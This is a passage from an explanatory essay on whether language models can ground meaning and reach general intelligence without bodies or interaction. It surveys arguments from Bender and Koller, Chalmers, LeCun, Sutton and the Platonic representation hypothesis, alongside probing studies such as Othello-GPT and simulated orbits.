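They illustrate this with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would associate "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, so its words would have full sensorimotor grounding. Yet it would only be predicting the next item in recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model predicts the next item in other people's writing. If having only recordings cuts a language model off from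 the world, it cuts this network off too. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the network would probably speak more convincingly, because its recordings would contain far more information than text does about how the world works, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

Three other kinds of grounding on the list also fail to connect words to the things they refer to, which only referential grounding does. Relational grounding connects words to other words, communicative grounding consists of speakers agreeing on what they mean, and epistemic grounding connects words to entries in a database.

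According to the theories they draw on, reference depends mainly on a causal connection and a history of learning or selection that gives an internal state a job it can fail at. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a brain cell that evolved to detect edges can fire when there is no edge.

A text-trained model is causally connected to the world through the people who wrote its training data. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and can refer to it only because they learned the word from others. To explain how a model could also acquire the job of representing the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters reward truthful answers. The model's answers are then judged on whether they are true as well as on how well they predict the next word.

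This last step is the weakest. Raters reward answers they believe and like, so the training may give a model the job of convincing raters. Automatic checking, where possible, fits the account better because whether a program runs does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The account also explains why a body might make no difference. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which separate software then carried out. Nobody adjusted the model according to whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body did nothing to ground the model's words. On this view, giving a general-purpose model a robot as a tool would help ground its words only if the model learned from the results of the robot's movements.

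### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed the grounding objection directly at language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the purposes for which people use them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out the communicative intent behind it, such as getting someone to open a window. If a model is trained only to predict text, its training data contains many expressions but no intents, so they argue that it cannot learn how the two are related.

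In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only need to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it repeats something B used to say, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the message. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave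 the same plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

This argument combines a claim about meaning with a forecast. Bender and Koller expected any system that had learned only from form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They rewrote the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. The revision protects the argument from this evidence but removes the forecast, leaving only the intuition that the octopus's messages, however helpful, mean nothing.

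Bender and Koller can reply that they limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text. Later models have also been trained with human feedback and automatic checks, and many with pictures. But on this defence, their argument doesn't apply to a model such as GPT-6 Astra. Pictures don't seem to explain the improvement either. Chalmers notes that OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4, one that took only text and one that also took images, on law school exams and other standard tests, and that their scores were typically equal or very close.

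Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. They define a program's meaning as the outputs it gives for each input, which this training data would not include. Reinforcement learning on code that the training system runs now supplies that information. By their definition, a model could therefore learn what programs mean without a body, as long as it learned from something besides text.

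### Can words get their meaning from each other?

Piantadosi and Hill object that the octopus argument assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because customers buy them to get letters delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Philosophers call these relations the word's conceptual role.

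Text could teach these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. Astronomers can likewise work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, since gravity produces those movements, and physicists can sometimes recover the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, and that a body and senses like ours might give machines the richest understanding of language. But they think these would enrich meaning that is already there, much as learning the chemical composition of water added to what people already meant by the word.

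Bender and Koller defined meaning by what speakers intend, so examples of words that don't refer to objects only partly answer their argument. Piantadosi and Hill have a weaker answer on intentions. They think large models probably do some implicit planning of what their sentences will achieve, but they admit that this is cruder than human planning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a different problem. Many different webs of relations could be coherent, and one web can fit many different sets of things. If "left" and "right" were swapped in every book, a model trained on those books would find the same pattern of relations with the names exchanged. Nothing in the pattern would show which hand each word referred to, so something outside the web has to settle what the words refer to.

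The history of words might be enough to connect them to what they refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a model trained on a community's writing may inherit reference from it, as people do with the name of the mathematician Peano. Harnad's example suggests the reply that a person who picks up the name "Peano" already has a first language grounded in experience, which a model lacks. But it isn't obvious why the causal chain from Peano to the name should work only for listeners who have seen other people. About half of the language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

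### Chalmers on whether thought needs senses

Chalmers challenges the premise that thought requires senses, using his pure thinker, an imaginary being that has never had any. He argues that even if some concepts depend on the senses, others may not. The concept "red" plausibly depends on them, but the critic's conclusion requires that all concepts do, including "two", which plausibly doesn't. Psychologists still debate how far human concepts rest on perception, but Chalmers reads the evidence as favouring a mixture, with mathematical concepts among the abstract ones. He adds that findings about people would not rule out a machine that thinks differently.

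He accepts that a being without senses would miss more than colours. It could describe walking or riding a bicycle only theoretically, and it might understand space mathematically without knowing how space looks or feels.

Critics can point out that no human pure thinker is known. Chalmers himself thinks that a person born without any working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never learn to think. Helen Keller is no counterexample, because she had touch, taste and smell and was not born deaf or blind. Chalmers's argument therefore shows at most that senses are not part of what thinking is. It does not explain how a machine could learn to think without them, which a language model would have to do from text.

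Chalmers expects that a powerful model given information as images and another given the same information as written descriptions would do about equally well on tasks set in words. A large and lasting advantage for the model with images would be evidence against his view. The near-equal scores of the two GPT-4 versions fit his view, but they are weak evidence for it because nobody controlled what information each version received.

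### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had improved senses and movement over perhaps a billion years, whereas abstract thought was recent. People find seeing and walking easy because they inherit the results of that long evolution.

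Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, turned a similar observation into a research programme in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). His argument has this form:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that could sense and move about than to get from those animals to language and reasoning.
2. So sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.
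3. So researchers should start with complete robots that cope with the real world, and add abilities gradually.

Brooks built his robots in layers. The lowest might keep a robot from bumping into things, the next make it wander, and another send it towards places that looked worth exploring. Each layer connected sensors fairly directly to motors, without a central description of the room to keep up to date. The robot could look at the room instead because, as Brooks put it, the world is its own best model. One of his group's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drinks cans.

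Brooks's second step is questionable, because the time evolution took is a poor measure of how hard something is to engineer. Engineers can use written knowledge, which played no part in most of evolution. Language models reached graduate-level mathematics without first learning to walk, so his order of development is not the only possible one. A defender can answer that people with bodies wrote the training text, so the models still relied on what evolution had produced. That is plausible, but it implies that a machine can gain much of the benefit of a body without having one.

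Moravec's observation holds up better, because it concerned which skills would be hard to engineer, not what understanding requires. In its usual form it is also easy to test, since it would be obsolete if robots caught up. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun repeated it in Paris in 2026, saying that there were no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars and that no machine could do what a house cat does.

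### LeCun's calculation

LeCun's best-known argument compares how much data reaches a child with how much text a language model trains on. He gave the figures to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, in 2026. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or roughly eleven hours a day. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. For two eyes that gives

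$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

LeCun estimates that the text used to pre-train a large model contains about as much data as a four-year-old has taken in through sight, and that a person would need some 400,000 years to read it. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI.

LeCun used different numbers in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes per second and a training run contains 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each.

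| | 2024 figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Waking time by age four | 16,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Rate of visual data | 20 million bytes/s | 2 million bytes/s |
| Visual data by age four | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's data relative to text | about 58 times as much | about the same |

Within two years, LeCun's estimates no longer showed the child receiving more data than a language model, because he had lowered his figure for the optic nerve and raised the one for text. His conclusion did not change, so the quantity of data was evidently never his main reason for it. The argument has to rest on the kind of data the child receives.

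Bytes are a poor measure of that. By the 2026 figures, an hour of looking at a blank wall delivers 7.2 billion bytes, roughly as many as ten thousand novels. What we see usually changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the signal is predictable. If only 1% of it were new, the child would have taken in about a hundredth as much as the model. Text is repetitive too, though much less so. LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works. That may well be true, but calculating the number of bytes doesn't establish it.

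Blind children are a more serious problem for LeCun's argument. A child born blind may receive none of these 10¹⁴ bytes and still learns to talk, reason and get around. LeCun could reasonably answer that children can learn the same things about objects through touch, hearing and movement. But he could then no longer rely on his calculation, which counts only data from the optic nerve, and would need to show that some smaller stream of experience provides what text cannot.

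LeCun's figures are useful for comparing how efficiently people and machines learn. If his estimate for the optic nerve is even roughly right, a sighted child receives an enormous amount of data, as a language model does. Such comparisons should count this data, but people often say that children learn from very little.

His conclusion is also about text alone, and the leading models now train on images as well. But according to The Next Web, LeCun thinks that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text misses most of how the physical world behaves.

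### LeCun's verdict in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build world models, his proposed alternative to language models. He therefore has a financial interest in language models failing, although he held the same opinion while he worked at Meta, which was building them.

He told Gamble that today's models are useful but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. He made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. He said language models are "never going to get there" on everyday tasks that take some common sense and planning. Brown University reports that he called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world in his April lecture. He was also cautious about his own approach, saying that within five years researchers might at best be convinced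 that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Most of these claims can be tested. LeCun says, for instance, that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions. GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3, where it wrote a program to check its own predictions, counts against that. He also told Gamble that the true property of intelligence is solving problems one has not trained for, and ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this. He could reply that small games with fixed rules are more like mathematics and code than the physical world.

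Robots are therefore a fairer test of LeCun's position, provided that everyone agrees beforehand on what counts as a language model. If a model that learned by predicting tokens, including tokens made from images, could do ordinary housework with an unfamiliar robot, LeCun would be wrong that such a model is helpless. If it could do so only after training on large amounts of robot data, he could fairly say that text and pictures lack something essential.

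## The argument that scale and multimodal training are enough

Many AI researchers doubt that training on text and pictures leaves out anything essential. They expect larger models, trained on more of both, to overcome the faults that critics describe. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that text might make other kinds of data unnecessary. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), he assumes that the part of the world relevant to humans shows up in language. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that scaling is sufficient, though not necessarily efficient, and that training on pictures should help with text and vice versa.

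The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model cannot predict text really well unless it represents what the text is about. To continue "She left the ice cream in the car all afternoon, and when she came back", it helps to represent that parked cars get hot and ice cream melts.
2. Images and video supply much of what text leaves out.
3. General methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight.
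4. So developers should keep scaling up general training, and need not design in a body or a theory of how objects behave.

### The Bitter Lesson

The third premise comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Chess researchers had spent years giving programs a human understanding of the game, but the system that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, helped by programs that learned from playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

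Sutton argues that building human knowledge into a system always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a method that can use more computing power overtakes the system. He attributes this to computing becoming much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project.

This history gives good reason to distrust plans to program common sense into a machine by hand, but less reason to bet on language models in particular. LeCun's world models would also learn from data and could use more computing power, so Sutton's lesson doesn't favour either approach. Training on human writing may not even fit the lesson well, because pre-training fills a model with people's discoveries, and Sutton wanted "AI agents that can discover like we can" rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. Reinforcement learning, in which a model finds its own solutions,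 is closer to what he had in mind.

His examples also come from fields where computers could play millions of games or developers could collect large datasets. Robots have had neither advantage, although *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that general-purpose models will catch up with specialised ones in robotics too.

### How images enter a language model

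For the second premise to help, a network that predicts tokens has to take in pictures. The usual method starts by cutting a picture into small squares called patches. If the picture is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14, the number of patches is

$$\left(\frac{336}{14}\right)^2 = 24^2 = 576$$

Each patch contains 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. The image encoder turns the patches into 576 vectors, each of which also reflects the rest of the picture, and a projection gives them the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. The model then processes them like extra tokens in its prompt, equivalent to about 400 words of English.

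The projection can be simple. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. LLaVA, an influential early multimodal model, used a two-layer network for the projection.

Alternatively, developers can train one network on text and images from the start, so that the images influence all its weights. In both designs, the model receives vectors computed from the pixels, which can contain details that no caption would include.

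Processing video this way takes a lot of computing. Suppose a developer merges each block of four patches to reduce the load, which leaves 144 tokens per picture. At one frame per second, a minute of video then takes 60 × 144 = 8,640 tokens. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so the whole fall could happen between two frames. More frames would capture it, but the number of tokens would rise in proportion. This helps explain LeCun's complaint that image tokens miss how the physical world behaves, although the complaint is partly about limits on computing power.

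### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

The first premise is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody can list everything a newspaper describes. Researchers do know exactly what a transcript of a board game describes. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The transcripts gave only the square played on each turn. The network never saw a board or the rules, and learned only to predict legal moves.

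To test whether the network represented the board anyway, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the contents of each square from the network's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes a game. Researchers train the probe on many games and then test it on new ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports the original accuracies as 0.76–0.79 for linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, and 0.88–0.98 for nonlinear ones.

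The higher figures are weaker evidence than they look because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* warns, a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it may be computing the board itself from traces of the moves. Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry in 2023 by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, which let a simpler linear probe recover the board. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports accuracy above 99% for linear decoding.

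Even a linear probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, because someone who remembered who had played on each Othello square, and ignored every flip, would still get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how accurate this method would be, and finds that the evidence that the model represents the board internally is strongest when the squares are labelled "mine" and "theirs".

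A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that this worked even for some boards that ordinary play could never produce. The paper accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and used it to predict moves, but denies that this alone justifies calling it understanding.

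Researchers have found related structures in models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that Meta's Llama-2 encodes geographical location and calendar time linearly, so a weighted sum of its activations for a place name estimates the place's location. On its own, a map found by a probe is weaker evidence than the edited Othello board, because the model may not use the map. Researchers also found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned a word for later in a line of verse. When they suppressed or replaced the word, the model wrote a different line, so a network trained to predict one token at a time can evidently plan beyond the next token.

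Researchers still dispute whether models can use what they represent. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that the representations a model forms while reading a prompt may not be available for its later predictions. The paper itself claims that a few worked examples get models to use these representations.

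### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The best-known evidence against the first premise comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which used simulated planets to test whether a network that predicts orbits also discovers the force that causes them. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems.

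Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They distrusted ordinary probes, because many different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations. Instead, they looked at how the network generalised from a little new information. They gave it some further training on the forces acting on planets, let it predict the rest, and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. Newton's law is on the left below, and one of the formulas they found is on the right:

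$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \qquad\qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

The second formula leaves out distance. The search also gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

Orbits reveal very little about a planet's own mass, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so no network could work out the full force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force readings from every system they tested. They also retrained the network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it still failed to find the law.

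They reached a similar conclusion about Othello. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time. But when they trained it on new tasks, it tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on each. It had apparently represented only as much of the board as it needed to predict legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) likewise describes earlier findings that Othello-GPT's internal model is fragmented.

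The network did better in the paper's tests than this conclusion suggests. In one new task, it had to identify which colour had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time with pre-training on moves, compared with 75.4% without. Predicting moves had taught it a good deal about the board, even if its knowledge was incomplete.

Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses in each system were fixed, so each force was a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the sun. Most of the models' force predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data. The trial used only five solar systems and models from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence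 about current models.

### Why the network missed the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with an unrelated random vector for each bin. It had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it did so poorly. Without a good representation of space, it could hardly work out the distances that Newton's law requires.

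Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use. Then they probed for the forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse. In this table, 1 would mean that a linear probe could read the quantity perfectly:

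| Past positions available | Forces | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it had a long history of positions, but computed the force when it had only two, which were too few to fit an orbit. The long history also gave more accurate predictions, so training the network only to predict did not favor Newton's method of computing the force.

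These probe results do not show that the network would apply the force to a new problem, which is what Vafa and colleagues required. But they do explain how a model can predict very well without learning the law. The first premise should therefore be that a model learns to represent whatever improves its predictions, which may be a regularity in the data instead of its cause. Predicting a wider range of things could make a model find the cause, since ellipses would not help it predict falling apples or tides. That is a reason to train on varied data, and nobody has shown that this approach fails.

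The repair is awkward for anyone who relies on Sutton, because Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions after already knowing that Newton's equations need only two. More data helped the original design, but with diminishing returns.

### Do vision and language models learn the same thing?

Huh and colleagues made a bolder proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argue that as networks become more capable, those trained on pictures and those trained on text will converge on the same statistical model of reality, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. A photograph and its caption, for example, both depend on the same scene. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. If the hypothesis is right, training on either text or pictures would eventually produce the same model, and training on both would mainly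 reduce the amount of data needed.

They prove a version of this for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. For certain training methods, the best possible network gives two observations $a$ and $b$ a similarity, up to a constant, of

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If waves appear four times as often near beaches as in general, the similarity of waves and beaches is $\log 4$. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, the frequencies are the same in photographs and descriptions, so the two networks arrive at the same similarities. In a real example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and then by how colour words occur together in text. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

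Real captions violate the one-to-one assumption, because thousands of photographs fit "a dog on a lawn". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or whether a picture can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues measured similarity using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For a picture of a lighthouse, a vision model picks the ten most similar pictures. A language model, given only the captions, picks the ten captions most similar to the lighthouse's. The score is the share of the ten items that appear on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 matches out of ten, when chance would give about 0.1 matches. They left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

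Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models depends on the size of the collection. Using slightly different models, they got 0.135 with 1,024 pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models match a lighthouse with another lighthouse because nothing else is close. In a huge one, the vision model might choose a lighthouse photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses one on the same coast. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so size alone does not explain the drop. When the lists of closest matches grew with the collection, to 1% of its items, agreement between vision and language held steady. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

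Koepke and colleagues also reported that newer language models no longer become more similar to vision models as they improve at reasoning tests. In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that poor captions were to blame. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its similarity to a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Similarity scores rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But the researchers found no significant correlation with skill at mathematics, and they too used 1,024 pairs at a time, so they did not address the objection about fine detail.

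Some of the apparent convergence comes from the methods used to measure it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other on a common measure of overall similarity. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity in larger models mostly disappeared for measures of overall geometry but remained for measures of nearest neighbours.

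*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that matching patterns may be spurious, and suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve. Murphy and Brostow partly do this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). They found the change in activations that pushes Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, from "dog" towards "elephant". Using a rotation fitted on other words, they converted this change into the coordinates of Qwen3-VL-2B, a multimodal model, and added it while that model was processing a photograph of a dog. The model then reported an elephant.

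Qwen had been trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with image classifiers trained without text. A word's rotated vector raised the score of the corresponding category above almost all others. This is better evidence of a shared structure than similarity scores, because the transferred vectors changed the models' behavior. But the evidence concerns whole categories, such as dogs and elephants, which people chose as labels for the classifiers, so it is compatible with what Koepke and colleagues found.

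These results give little support to Sutskever's version of the view, in which text makes pictures redundant. The version that includes training on pictures does not depend on convergence. If vision models capture details that language models do not, that is a reason to train on both text and pictures.

### Objections about data

Critics also argue that scaling will run into diminishing returns. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that performance follows a power law in the amount of data. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to $D^{-0.1}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. Halving that part would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much data, and there isn't a thousand times as much good text. Images and video add to the supply of data, and developers can also use computing power for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as they did before scores on the ARC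 puzzles rose. This answer is consistent with Sutton's argument, but it implies that making pre-training bigger was not enough.

Another objection is that some knowledge is never written down or filmed. People can't say in numbers how hard they squeeze an egg, and a camera doesn't record force. Huh and colleagues recognise that different senses carry different information, since touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. They also say that robotics has not shown the same convergence as vision and language, partly because slow, expensive hardware limits the data.

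Defenders can answer that force often has visible effects, such as a sponge denting or an overloaded shelf sagging. A robot might also manage without knowing the right force in advance, by squeezing gently and checking whether the egg moves. This seems least likely to work in tasks where a mistake is quick and permanent. Isola counts poor physical and causal understanding among the obstacles that newer models are starting to overcome.

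The last objection is that a model trained on recordings never intervenes. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, so the probability of a storm given a low reading is high:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) > P(\text{storm})$$

Forcing the needle down changes nothing about the weather:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{do}(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm})$$

Here "do" means setting the reading instead of observing it. A system that had only watched barometers and weather could not tell from the correlation whether low readings cause storms, but anyone who can move the needle can quickly find out.

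But text and video also record what happened when people intervened. A physics book explains that a barometer's needle responds to air pressure, and a cooking video shows what heat does to an egg. People also learn much of what they know about causes from such records, since few have tested a vaccine or split an atom. Othello-GPT's synthetic training games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves, much like a randomised experiment, although the network made none of the moves itself.

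This answer works for questions that somebody has already investigated and recorded, but it does not help a model determine the state of a particular object in front of it. For example, something has to pick up a jar to find out whether it is full or its lid is stuck.

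## The argument that general ability must come from acting in the world

Picking up a jar to find out whether it is full is a small experiment. Many researchers think general intelligence depends on experiments like this. As in the barometer example, watching alone is often not enough to learn what causes what.

Two groups of AI developers rely on this idea but disagree about how much the type of body matters. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and LeCun's AMI Labs build world models, which need video and records of interaction but no particular body. Makers of humanoid robots think a human shape is itself an advantage.

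### A lamp and a fan

Imagine a box with a lamp and a fan that go on and off by themselves. An observer records how often each combination occurs:

| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 40% | 10% |
| Lamp off | 10% | 40% |

Two different wirings would produce these figures. The lamp might control the fan, so that the fan runs 80% of the time when the lamp is on and 20% of the time when it is off. Or the fan might control the lamp, with the same probabilities. Both wirings predict the same four numbers, so the observer could watch for a year without learning which is right. Switching the lamp on by hand is more informative:

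$$P(\text{fan on} \mid \text{do}(\text{lamp on})) = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if the lamp controls the fan} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the fan controls the lamp} \end{cases}$$

If the fan runs in 16 of 20 trials, that result is about 47 times as probable under the first wiring as under the second.

An observer who saw that a lamp always came on before a fan would have some evidence that the lamp turned on the fan, but a hidden timer could be switching on both in that order. Watching does settle some cases. If rain and the use of a garden sprinkler are unrelated to each other but both are associated with wet grass, the wet grass is probably not causing either of them.

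Programs that learn from recordings can make this kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by copying people. The car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the program may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road. It would score well on more recordings but fail as soon as it had to drive.

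A viewer could also learn this from a film of someone else testing the lamp, as long as the viewer knew that the person had chosen when to press the switch. The argument doesn't require a physical body either, because GPT-6 Astra was already intervening when it pressed keys in ARC-AGI-3 to see what moved.

A system may also learn how to experiment without having experimented. *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) describes a program trained only on recordings of an expert that tested which variables affected which and then used what it had found. Given a new problem, the program ran its own tests and found causal links that had not appeared in the recordings. It had to act to solve the new problem, but it had learned the method by imitation. This is a serious difficulty for the view that general ability must come from acting.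 It is easier to defend the claim that a system must be able to act when it meets something new.

### Kittens, babies and children who cannot walk

The best-known animal evidence is an experiment with pairs of kittens that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They kept most of the kittens in the dark except for three hours a day in a round enclosure with striped walls. In each pair, one kitten walked around in a harness, linked by a bar to a small gondola that carried the other. The kitten in the gondola saw much the same stripes go past but could not control the movement.

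After an average of about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens behaved normally. They put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The kittens from the gondola had not learned to do these things, although their visual input had been nearly the same.

The result is often overstated. The gondola kittens behaved normally after two days of walking freely in a lit room, so they had missed some practice but could still learn. The tests also measured how well the kittens used sight to guide movement, not problem solving. A kitten in a gondola has little reason to pay attention, and Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking around if they had something interesting to watch.

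In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013), Dahl and colleagues gave some babies who could not yet crawl practice at driving a motorised cart. When an experimenter later lowered the babies over a visual cliff, the hearts of those who had practised sped up more than the hearts of those who had not. The researchers chose at random which babies got the cart, so this is good evidence that controlling their own movement helps babies learn to be wary of heights. But these babies learned it by driving a cart, which suggests that legs are not essential.

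Children with severe motor impairments are a better test of whether general ability needs movement. Cerebral palsy is hard to interpret because the injury that impairs movement may also impair thinking. Spinal muscular atrophy is more informative because it mainly affects the nerve cells that control muscles. In 2002, von Gontard and colleagues reported that the average intelligence of 96 children and adolescents with the disease was in the normal range and no lower than that of healthy children, though some had mild forms and could walk. In 2017, Polido and colleagues reported that children with the most severe form, who can barely move, had difficulty matching pictures, but these children also miss much ordinary schooling and play.

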